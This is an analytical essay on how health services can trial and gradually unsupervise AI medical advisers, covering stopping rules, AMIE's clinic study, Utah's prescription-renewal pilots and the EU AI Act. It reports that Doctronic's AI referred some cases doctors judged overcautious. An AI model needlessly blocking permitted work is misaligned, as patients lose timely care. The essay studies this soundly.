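A perfect test with an immediate result would prevent 84 harms, because the service would release a good adviser and never a bad one. With no information, the best choice is never to release, which prevents none. In Fisher's terms, this difference of 84 is the value of full information, and the trial captures 64 of it. Nearly half of the missing 20 comes from making most callers wait three months for an adviser that is probably good. About 7 come from passing a bad adviser by mistake, 2 from harm during the trial and 1 from rejecting a good adviser.

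Seeking stronger proof would do more harm than it prevented. A trial with 47,000 requests in each arm would take 9.4 months. Releasing the adviser only if the trial showed a clear improvement would then prevent about 29 harms on average. A stopping rule could reduce the harm a bad adviser did during the trial, but even if it prevented all of that harm, the average would be about 57, still below 64.

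The service can also combine the small trial with monitoring afterwards. If withdrawal takes six months, the combination prevents about 69 harms, compared with 48 for monitoring alone. It is better than an immediate monitored release if withdrawal takes longer than about 2.2 months.

### How quickly could the service withdraw a bad adviser?

After a full release, the service would receive as many requests in nine days as the trial does in three months, so it would collect enough cases quickly. Following patients up, obtaining hospital records, ruling out other causes and getting somebody to make a decision would take longer. If follow-up takes a month, the records arrive a month later and the board meets every quarter, the process easily takes three months.

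Follow-up can be slow in a trial too, but the delay does less harm than it does under a full release. Each extra month between the trial and the release adds about 3 expected harms, because most callers are still waiting for an adviser that is probably good. Each extra month before withdrawing a fully released adviser adds 6.

The calculation also assumes that the service can go back to the status quo. Suppose it closes the nurse line when it releases the adviser, would need a year to reopen it, and has nothing better than the bad adviser to offer callers in the meantime. Even if it detected the problem after one month, the bad version would be in use for 13 months. The expected benefit of the monitored release would fall from 78 harms prevented to 6, so most of that benefit depends on keeping the nurse line open.

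### Whether the harms can be counted

Comparing the harms requires counting them and attributing them to a cause, and both can be difficult. Teoh and colleagues had to read descriptions of individual Waymo crashes to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported them to the police, and they warn that this method is unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. Deciding whether a hospital admission was avoidable, and whether the advice contributed to it, takes at least as much judgement.

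A full release also leaves no control group, unless the service keeps a random share of callers, perhaps a tenth, on the nurse line. The group would be small, but serving it would also keep some nurses in their jobs.

A figure for total harm doesn't show who is harmed. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He thinks the public would rightly reject this. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and argues that a system should have to meet several conditions, including that it reduces total harm and does not substantially shift risk onto an identifiable group.

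The example is deliberately extreme, and Koopman doesn't expect it to happen. But the adviser could plausibly halve serious harms overall while doubling them for people who don't speak the service's main language, and this would be a success by the calculation. The health service can add a separate limit for each vulnerable group, although the trial would include too few people from each group to detect anything but a large increase in harm.

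The value of a trial also depends on how long the adviser stays the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of when to pause AI development for safety research, allows for knowledge losing value as systems become more capable. In one setting, half of that value is lost with each unit of progress. The model also counts the hazard people face during the learning. If the developer replaces the adviser after six months and the trial reveals nothing about the new version, the trial prevents about 9 harms instead of 64, because the good version is in full use for just three months. An agreement to keep supplying the tested version would make the trial more valuable.

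### Causing harm and allowing it

The calculation treats a harm caused by the adviser as equal to a harm it could have prevented. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. For example, most would agree that a surgeon must not kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. On this view, the health service would be more responsible for a death caused by its new adviser than for one it failed to prevent by delaying the adviser's release.

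One way to test the objection is to give caused harms more weight than prevented ones. Weighted by probability, the trial and later release prevent a net total of about 73 harms if the adviser is good and add about 9 if it is bad. Never releasing the adviser would be the better choice only if a caused harm counted more than eight times as much as a prevented one.

That comparison assumes that the good version harms only people who would have come to harm anyway. It may instead protect ten people and harm five others. If every harm under the adviser falls on someone who would otherwise have been fine, the plan prevents about 151 harms and causes about 86. Holding back is then better if a caused harm counts more than about 1.75 times as much as a prevented one, a weight that many people might accept. The health service could learn more about this during silent running by checking whether the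 adviser and the nurses make mistakes on the same cases.

The distinction between causing harm and allowing it has less force for a health service than for a passer-by. The service already runs the nurse line and owes its callers proper care, so if a nurse wrongly tells someone to stay at home, the service has caused the resulting harm too. Someone harmed by the nurse line could complain, as fairly as someone harmed by the adviser, that the service had a safer alternative. A start-up with no patients can more plausibly say that it merely allows harm if it doesn't launch.

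Consent also matters. People in the trial have agreed to the risk, which weakens the objection in their case, but people who call after a general release may not know there was a choice.

### If the probabilities are guesses

The 30% figure is the experts' judgement, but the result does not depend much on its exact value. The trial is a better choice than never releasing the adviser or releasing it for good if the chance of the bad version is between about 3% and 78%. Below that range, the delay does more harm than the trial's information is likely to prevent, and above it, the adviser is too likely to fail for a trial to be justified. Among these three options, experts should therefore choose the trial whether they put the chance at 10% or 50%. If the alternative is a monitored release with a six-month withdrawal, the lower limit rises to about 15%.

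The size of the danger matters more. If the bad version doubled serious harms instead of tripling them, it would have a 29% chance of passing the trial. The trial plan would then prevent about 54 harms, while a monitored release with a six-month withdrawal would prevent 66, because the bad version would do less damage each month and the trial would be less likely to detect it. A monitored release would be better unless withdrawal took about ten months or longer. The service should ask its experts how bad the adviser might be as well as how likely it is to be bad.

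### If the alternative is an untested chatbot

People who can't use the adviser may ask a general chatbot instead of calling a nurse. Suppose that, with those chatbots included, the status quo leads to 15 serious harms per 10,000 requests rather than 10. The good version would then prevent 10 harms a month, and the bad version would add 15. Releasing the adviser permanently would prevent 60 harms in expectation, whereas under the original figures it would add 60.

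The trial would still do better, preventing about 140, but the harm from delay also rises. A monitored release would now be the best choice if the service could withdraw a bad version within about six months. If the status quo is worse than 12.5 per 10,000, even a permanent release is better than none.

This gives the health service a good reason to find out what callers do now before it debates the adviser. It can't assume that chatbots are dangerous, because they might be safer than the nurse line. A developer also has an obvious interest in making the alternative look as bad as possible.

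### Catastrophic outcomes and the timing of superintelligence

A small chance of a very large harm could outweigh all these figures. The adviser might have a flaw that appears only in a new epidemic, when it gives everyone the same dangerous advice. A trial of 3,000 ordinary requests would not reveal this. But the number of users limits the damage. If the worst case is serious harm to all 10,000 people who call in a month, its overall probability would have to exceed about 0.6%, or one in 150, to outweigh the 64 harms that the trial plan prevents. The service can also reduce the maximum damage by releasing the adviser to fewer people.

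No such limit exists for an AI system that could kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom nevertheless argues against most long delays in launching AI far more capable than people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but postponing the operation means living with a daily risk that adds up. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that such an AI might cure.

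His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it arrives safely and ends ageing, they have 1,400, which is the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when

(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

That model allows only a choice between now and never. Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research continues. With an initial risk p, a yearly death rate of m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one, and a risk that declines at rate r, the best time to launch is

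t = (1/r) × ln[p(m0 + r)/(m0 - m1)]

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. For an initial risk of 20%, it gives these results:

| Fall in the risk each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

If safety improves slowly, people die during the wait while the launch becomes only slightly safer. If it improves fast, a short wait is enough. In the middle row of the table, the launch would still have about a 10% chance of killing everyone.

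In a later model, the decision makers don't know the risk but can run safety tests. Instead of fixing a launch date, they do best to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to take place once the system exists, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This resembles the health service's plan, except that the service can learn by exposing a few thousand people and withdraw the adviser if it fails, while the developers of a system that could kill everyone have to learn whether it is safe before they launch it.

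*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive today, and much of the criticism concerns this choice. One critic on LessWrong argues that the conclusions depend heavily on this assumption, while the wording makes them sound general. The reply was that the title already mentions existing people, and that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they also care relatively little about people in other countries. In a preface to the paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and acknowledges that he left out the interests of future generations. Including them could reverse the answer, since his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction and future lives count.

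Bostrom also accepts that anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait, but does not estimate how likely they are. The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient decides about their own operation, whereas a few companies or governments would decide about superintelligence for everyone. Bostrom recognises that people's interests differ, since the old and the ill gain most from an early launch and the young and healthy lose less by waiting. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally gamble on risks of a few percent, but worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even higher risks.

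The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a far longer delay than Bostrom does. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group called for postponing superintelligence until 2040. Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 14 years for someone who puts the initial risk at 80% and expects it to fall by 10% a year. Someone who also counts future generations could reach the same date with a much lower estimate of the risk.

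Even a delay that seems justified can do harm. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or it could move the work to less careful developers. Computing hardware could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly afterwards. He does not claim these outcomes are certain, and he accepts that a call for a pause could also do good by attracting money to safety research.

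## Exposing people in stages and deciding when to stop

The health service's plan gives the AI adviser 1,000 requests a month for three months before any wider release. That limits the number of people at risk, but it doesn't protect those who take part. The service can protect them by having professionals check the adviser's work closely at first and less closely as good evidence builds up. Before starting the trial, the service also has to decide what would make it stop.

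### From live supervision to spot checks

After silent running, organisers usually reduce human checks in four stages.

| Stage | What a professional does | What should open the next stage | What people lose at the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | Watches each exchange and can interrupt | Few interventions, from supervisors who have shown that they notice errors | Someone who sees confusion or distress as it happens |
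| Approval in advance | Checks each output before it takes effect | Approvers rarely make a change that matters | The chance to stop bad advice before anyone follows it |
| Full review afterwards | Reads every case once the person has the advice | Enough cases without a serious error to rule out an unacceptable rate | The assurance that someone will read their case |
| Sampled review | Reads a share of cases, such as 5-10% | Nothing, as sampling continues for as long as the system is in use | |

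Organisers can skip a stage or change the order. Approving replies in advance is sometimes safer than supervising them live, because a patient may read a dangerous sentence before the supervisor reacts. But approval takes time, and someone with chest pain shouldn't wait an hour for a doctor to approve the advice to call an ambulance. Some medical chatbots use designs between these two. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* mentions Alan Health's chatbot Mo, whose replies a doctor must rate within 15 minutes, and Therabot, whose team monitors every response and contacts the patient if one is inappropriate.

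Reviewing cases afterwards works best when harm develops slowly. If the adviser tells someone to ignore an infected cut, a doctor who reads the conversation the next morning can still phone in time, but for a heart attack the next morning is usually too late. The health service could therefore move questions about rashes to this stage while a nurse still approves every answer about chest pain.

Sampling saves the most labour but misses the most errors. Suppose a fault affects one request in 1,000, or 10 of the service's 10,000 requests a month. A random 5% sample has a 60% chance of missing all 10, and a 10% sample has a 35% chance. The service can improve its chances of finding the fault by also reading all the riskiest cases, such as older people with chest pain whom the adviser told to stay at home.

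It shouldn't rely on the AI's own confidence to pick those cases. When Google tested its diagnostic chatbot AMIE on real patients, the model grew more confident as conversations went on, but its confidence was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right.

AI companies also release products in stages, as OpenAI did with its health feature, but they tend to limit who gets access instead of checking each answer. Limiting access reduces the number of people a fault can hurt, though early users can still receive bad answers that no professional has reviewed. Early users may also differ from later ones.

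### Counting what supervisors catch

Supervision can make an adviser look much safer than it is. Suppose supervisors catch 80% of the dangerous advice from the bad version. In 3,000 requests, that version would lead to 9 serious harms without supervision and 1.8 with it. The good version would lead to 1.5 without supervision. Anyone who counted only the harms would see almost no difference, and might remove the supervisors from an adviser that triples serious harm.

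The service should record every intervention and have doctors judge how dangerous the advice was. Interventions will far outnumber the harms they prevent, because people ignore some bad advice and recover from most of the rest.

Supervisors also miss some dangerous answers, because these are rare and it is hard to stay alert through hundreds of good ones. The service can measure how many they miss by having actors play patients in prepared conversations that contain a known error, without telling the supervisors which conversations these are. If the supervisors catch 10 of 20 errors, the adviser is probably giving about twice as many dangerous answers as they report.

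Even an alert supervisor can't see what the patient left out. If the patient doesn't mention a stiff neck and the adviser doesn't ask about it, the supervisor may notice that the question wasn't asked but won't know the answer.

Live supervision also takes a lot of staff time. If a conversation lasts 15 minutes, watching 1,000 a month takes 250 hours, or fewer than two full-time staff. Watching all 10,000 a month after a general release would take about 16 full-time staff, who would probably do more good by taking calls themselves.

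### Stopping rules

A stopping rule protects participants from organisers who get used to bad news. A team that has spent a year on an AI adviser can usually find a reason to treat each harmed patient as a special case. Dismissing harms this way is harder if everyone agreed beforehand how many would end the trial.

The table compares possible rules for the trial of 3,000 requests, assuming that nobody supervises the adviser and that the service learns of each serious harm immediately. With no early stop, the bad version would cause 6 more serious harms than the status quo.

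| Stop the trial at | Chance of stopping the good version | Chance of stopping the bad version | Extra harms from the bad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first serious harm | 78% | Almost 100% | 0.7 |
| The fifth serious harm | 2% | 94.5% | 3.3 |
| The fifth, or the third if it comes within 1,000 requests | 3% | 94.9% | 2.5 |

Stopping at the first harm protects participants best, but it would usually end the trial of an adviser that halves serious harms. Stopping at the fifth avoids this problem because an adviser can pass with at most four. After a fifth harm it has already failed, and continuing would expose people to risk for very little benefit.

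The early limit of three serious harms reduces the harm further with little downside. If three occurred in the first 1,000 requests, the experts' estimate of the chance that they had the good version would fall from 70% to 12%.

These rules are less effective when reports of harm are delayed. If the organisers learn of each harm a month after it happens, stopping at the fifth leads to about 5 extra harms instead of 3.3, which removes most of the benefit. The service could pause enrolment after the first few hundred requests until follow-up catches up. It could also monitor earlier signs of harm, such as ambulance calls within a day of the advice, although these are surrogate outcomes and some will be unrelated to the adviser.

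Some events should pause a trial even if they happen only once. If the adviser tells a parent to give a child ten times the safe dose of a medicine, the service should pause the trial and find out why, even if the parent noticed the mistake and the child is fine.

### Looking at the results more than once

Checking results repeatedly makes false findings more likely. Suppose the service runs the larger trial with a control arm, and the adviser is exactly as safe as the status quo. If the service tests for a difference once, at the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. The chance of at least one false finding rises to about 8% with two equally spaced tests as the data come in, 14% with five, and 19% with ten.

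The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, testing at about the 1.6% level each time keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Another common design requires overwhelming evidence early and less later, so that the last test is only slightly stricter than a single test would have been. The percentages in the table of stopping rules need no such correction because they already allow for checking after every request.

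It makes sense to stop a trial more readily for harm than for benefit. A false alarm about harm delays an adviser that is probably good, which in the running example means about 3 more expected serious harms for each month of delay, whereas a false finding of benefit could expose every caller to a dangerous adviser. Trials that stop as soon as the results look good also tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they are more likely to stop when chance has inflated the results.

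### Who decides to stop

Many drug trials have an independent monitoring board, a small group with no stake in the product that sees the results during the trial and recommends whether to continue. Board members can compare the harms in each arm, but the organisers usually shouldn't, because knowing which arm is ahead could affect whom they recruit and how they judge borderline cases.

For the AI adviser, the board might consist of an emergency doctor, a statistician and someone who uses the service. It would need full transcripts as well as totals to see whether harms share a cause, because two harms with the same cause are more worrying than two unrelated ones. It should also be able to halt enrolment without asking the developer. When University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on a Reddit forum, the university's ethics committee could only advise them, and they broke the forum's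 rules despite its advice.

### Keeping the same version

Each stage provides evidence only about the version of the adviser that went through it. If the developer replaces the model during full review, people will be using a system that no supervisor has watched. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* discusses a commentary in which the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of a related problem, "scope creep". Once a customer has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to make significant changes without facing the same scrutiny again.

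The health service can agree in advance how many stages the adviser will go back after each kind of change. A change to the questions it asks could mean repeating one stage, and a new underlying model could mean returning to silent running. The service can also run the new version on stored conversations to see where its advice differs from the old version's. If an outside company supplies the model, the contract should require the company to give notice before changing it.

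### AMIE at a Boston clinic

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested AMIE on real patients from April to November 2025. Patients at the hospital's primary care clinic chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who was due to receive a transcript and summary before the appointment.

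A doctor watched every conversation through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Seven doctors took turns in this role, with instructions to stop the conversation if:

- they had an immediate concern that someone would come to harm
- the AI caused the patient significant distress
- they saw potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop.

Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers paused recruitment as planned after the first ten patients, so that clinic staff could read all the transcripts and check that the supervision was working. They made no changes and resumed recruitment.

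One hundred patients completed a conversation with AMIE, and the supervisors stopped none of the conversations. They spoke to patients three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future.

AMIE also did fairly well at diagnosis. Eight weeks after the appointments, doctors determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. It was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and at the top of the list for 55. Doctors who didn't know which treatment plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in safety between its plans and those of the clinic's doctors, but rated its plans less practical and less cost-effective. The clinic's doctors had an advantage, since they could examine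 the patient and read the medical record, and many had also read AMIE's transcript.

### What zero stops proves

By the rule of three, no stops in 100 conversations rules out a stop rate above about 3%, or 300 per 10,000. But the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because the system had become slow. With only 50 conversations for each model, the limit for either one is about 6%.

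The result also depends on what counts as an intervention. Two of the supervisors' three remarks concerned possible emergencies. If those two count, the intervention rate was 2%, with an upper limit of about 6% for the two models together.

The patients also faced less danger than callers to a symptom service would. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Everyone had an appointment within days, so a doctor could correct a mistake. Because no patient had to go to the emergency department, the study couldn't show whether AMIE would recognise a patient who did.

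Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and were younger than the clinic's usual patients. They also knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed. For example, they may have been less inclined to argue with AMIE based on something they had read online.

The study in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* had no control group. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that it therefore can't support numerical claims about AMIE's benefit compared with the clinic's usual practice. They expect larger studies with controlled comparisons to follow.

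The supervising doctors never stopped AMIE, which is good evidence that the supervision was workable and that AMIE did not often alarm them. This justifies a larger supervised trial, but not removing the supervisors. The next safeguard, having the clinic's doctors read AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient, was less reliable than the trial's design suggests. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the clinic's doctors reported that they had not had a chance to read either one.

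### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has published a plan for gradually reducing supervision of Doctronic's AI system, which renews existing prescriptions. The plan moves from a doctor's approval of every case to spot checks. The system does more than give advice, since a pharmacy can act on its output directly, but the problem of when to reduce supervision is the same.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* allows the pilot under the state's regulatory sandbox. The parties signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated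 Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription or pill bottle. The AI checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

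Utah later approved a similar pilot by Legion for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce has published a comparison of the two pilots. Both reduce supervision in the same steps, but only Legion has to reach a stated level of agreement with doctors.

| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | About 190 common drugs | Maintenance drugs for mental health, such as antidepressants |
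| Doctor checks before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients, no pass mark | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement |
| After that | Review of 5-10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample |

Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor, but not what result would be good enough. Either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but the state has no stopping rule for deciding when to end the pilot.

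### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision. Without one, a patient could stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

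The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It wrote that the AI had to show consistent safety before the pilot moved on, and that the state's AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board then ratified the letter unanimously at its May meeting, according to its minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

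The state's answer is fairly convincing for the first phase, when a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. It is much weaker for the later phases, which were the reason for the pilot. The American College of Physicians objected to those phases, opposing renewals that an AI approves without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

Even in the first phase, the reviewing doctor depends on the information the AI has collected. Utah's AI office acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) that the pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has received, but not recent blood tests or a new diagnosis. The office added that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

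The memo also makes a reasonable case against requiring full records. Emergency departments, telehealth companies and pharmacists already renew or extend prescriptions with incomplete information, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A strict rule could exclude the people who would benefit most. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and document why any decline.

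The dispute led to changes. The memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and asking about signs of bleeding before renewing blood thinners. It also proposed that Doctronic delete a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In *Healthcare AI*, the office's presentation to the medical board, officials reported that one drug had come off the list and that they had updated the liability terms. Starting with full approval let critics get these changes made before the AI was renewing prescriptions on its own. Consulting the board before the launch would have been better still.

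### The first five months

TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a blood test, in 9%. When it passed a case on, the doctor thought this was right in 69% of cases and overcautious in 31%.

Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, including about 65 that the first doctor would not approve without knowing more. It would refer the other 280 cases to a doctor, about 87 of them unnecessarily. An unsafe renewal is more serious than an unnecessary referral, which takes up time, because it could injure someone.

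A second doctor reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because getting a second opinion only on disputed cases can raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals the first had approved, they would probably have questioned some.

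The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and their approval rate is the main evidence for moving to the next phase, which the company wants to do. That doesn't mean they were biased. Utah's AI office has started an independent review. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the programme, although the office also has an advisory group that includes several doctors and Mello.

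### How much 250 and 1,000 cases can show

About three months after the launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". But a doctor had approved each renewal, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctor together. Doctronic also has to report only the complaints and bad outcomes it knows about, and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company.

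The rule of three shows how little the first phase can establish. If the AI recommends renewal for 72% of the first 250 patients, doctors will check 180 renewals. Even if none is dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous renewals is about 170 per 10,000. After another 1,000 patients, the total would be 900 renewals, and if none were dangerous, the limit would fall to 33 per 10,000. These figures assume one renewal per patient and the same version of the AI throughout.

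The agreement lets Doctronic update its system during the pilot, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more medications. This might prevent some of the 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 requests, but the system could also approve some of the 193 requests that doctors thought it was right to refer. If Doctronic tunes the system this way, it should go back to the stage where every decision is approved in advance. Utah's AI office has said it is in no rush to reduce the system's overcaution.

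### Legion's pass marks

Legion's pass marks are an improvement because missing them gives the state a clear reason to refuse the next phase. They allow at most 4 disagreements in the first 250 requests and 9 in the next 1,000. If disagreements reached exactly those limits, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 3.6% based on the first phase and 1.6% based on the second.

| True rate of agreement with doctors | Chance of passing at 250 requests | Chance of passing at 1,000 requests |
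|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

Doctronic's 91% would fall far short of Legion's first mark of 98%, and even the more favorable 97% would miss it. This doesn't show that Doctronic's AI is less safe, because it handles a much wider range of drugs and the two companies' reviewers may count different things as disagreement. According to the office's presentation, doctors also agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with one another. If so, another doctor in the AI's place would miss Legion's mark too.

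A high pass mark may therefore reward reviewers who rarely object. It also counts all disagreements equally, so the AI would pass with four dangerous renewals but fail with five disagreements about paperwork. A better rule would set a strict limit on dangerous renewals and a looser one on other disagreements, and would use reviewers whom the company doesn't pay. Legion does have separate rules for some dangers. Its AI must immediately hand the patient over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

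### Where the pilots stand

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in its first phase. ABC News reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Accounts of the next phase differ. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. At Doctronic's rate of recommending renewal, full review would cover about 720 renewals and the 10% check about 72. If no dangerous renewals were found, the upper limit on their rate would be about 42 per 10,000 with full review and about 400 per 10,000 with the 10% check.

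*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state's programme included pilots by two other companies, Nolla and August AI. Doctronic's first 12 months ended later that month, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. Before doctors stop approving renewals in advance, the state should publish the independent review and set the pass mark that the original agreement left out.

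## Why trials and permissions are given a time limit

Utah's agreement with Doctronic runs for 12 months, and most other legal schemes for testing AI on people also have an end date. A time limit can apply to a trial, to permission to operate, or to how long a reviewer may take. Each kind of limit has different consequences when it expires.

| What the limit applies to | Example | What happens if nobody acts in time |
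|---|---|---|
| The trial | The health service may enrol callers for six months | Nobody else is exposed to the adviser |
| Permission to operate | The service may offer the adviser to all callers for one year | The service has to switch the adviser off |
| A reviewer's delay | The authority has 30 days to answer an application | The trial can go ahead |

### Limiting the trial

A time limit caps the harm a trial can do only if the organisers also limit how many people take part. If the health service sends 1,000 requests a month to the bad version of its adviser, six months of use will add 12 serious harms compared with the status quo. At 10,000 requests a month, it will add 120.

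An end date can also persuade opponents to accept a test of something they would refuse as a permanent rule. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre for seven months in 2006, then stopped charging and held a referendum. According to Jonas Eliasson's *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014), only about a third of residents supported the charge just before the trial, but a narrow majority then voted to keep it. The promise to stop was believable because drivers could go back to their old routes the next day. A health service cannot make the same promise if it closes its nurse line on the first day of a trial, because patients would have no nurse line to go back to.

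The main objection to time limits is that some harms appear after the trial has ended. Someone who follows an AI's advice to combine several debts into one longer loan may pay less each month during the trial but lose their home four years later. Organisers can reduce this problem by limiting the enrolment period but continuing to follow participants after it ends.

Deadlines also encourage organisers to use surrogate outcomes. An organiser with six months can find out the same day whether a doctor agrees with the advice, but may wait months for hospital records, and so is tempted to make agreement the main result.

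### Limiting permission to operate

When permission has an end date, the operator has to show that the adviser is worth keeping, instead of critics having to show that it is harmful to get permission withdrawn. The authority can also decide again when it knows more, without having to admit that its first decision was wrong.

In the running example, a time limit on permission is very valuable if the service skips the trial. Releasing the adviser to everyone and never withdrawing it adds an expected 60 serious harms over two years. If permission expires after 12 months and the review reliably identifies a bad version, the release instead prevents an expected 12 harms.

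An end date adds much less after a successful three-month trial, because the trial will already have ruled out most bad advisers. A reliable review after 12 months of full release would prevent about 3 more expected harms over the rest of the two years. But switching off the adviser for a month while somebody processes the renewal would cause about 3, because the adviser is probably good. The review should therefore finish before the permission expires.

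The longer people use a service, the harder it becomes to let its permission lapse. In March 2020 the US government let doctors prescribe controlled drugs by video without first seeing the patient in person, for as long as the COVID-19 emergency lasted. By the time the emergency ended, many patients relied on the arrangement. The government extended it three times between May 2023 and November 2024, the last time until December 2025. The extensions may well have been right, since a sudden stop could have left patients without medicine. But a time limit puts little pressure on an operator who expects an extension.

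Frequent reviews also make it harder for companies and services to plan. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act can be seen as a space for perpetual experimentation, and that this makes the law less stable. A hospital will hesitate to retrain its staff for an adviser it may have to switch off next year. That hesitation is useful if it keeps the nurse line open, but it also means the adviser may be at its worst in the first year.

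### Limiting how long a reviewer may take

Reviewers get more blame for approving a harmful trial than for delaying a useful one, so without a deadline they have little reason to hurry. In the running example, leaving an application unreviewed for six months would result in about 19 expected harms.

A deadline can also make reviewers careless. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and drugs that take until the deadline may simply be harder to judge. The FDA doesn't automatically approve a drug when the agency misses a deadline. Automatic approval is riskier, because an application can succeed without anyone having read it.

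A safer rule would send a late application to a more senior official, or automatically allow only a small trial in which a professional approves each answer.

### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets time limits for both the trial and the reviewer. It covers real-world tests of high-risk AI that take place outside a regulatory sandbox and before the system goes on the market. The health service's adviser would probably count as high-risk, since the Act's list includes systems for emergency patient triage.

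A test may last only as long as it needs to, and at most six months. The organiser can extend it by up to six more months without a new approval, but must notify the authority beforehand and explain why. The authority has to approve the plan before the test starts. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out.

The organiser must also meet these conditions:

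- Qualified people oversee the test, and vulnerable participants get suitable protection.
- Participants give informed consent, as Article 61 sets out.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.
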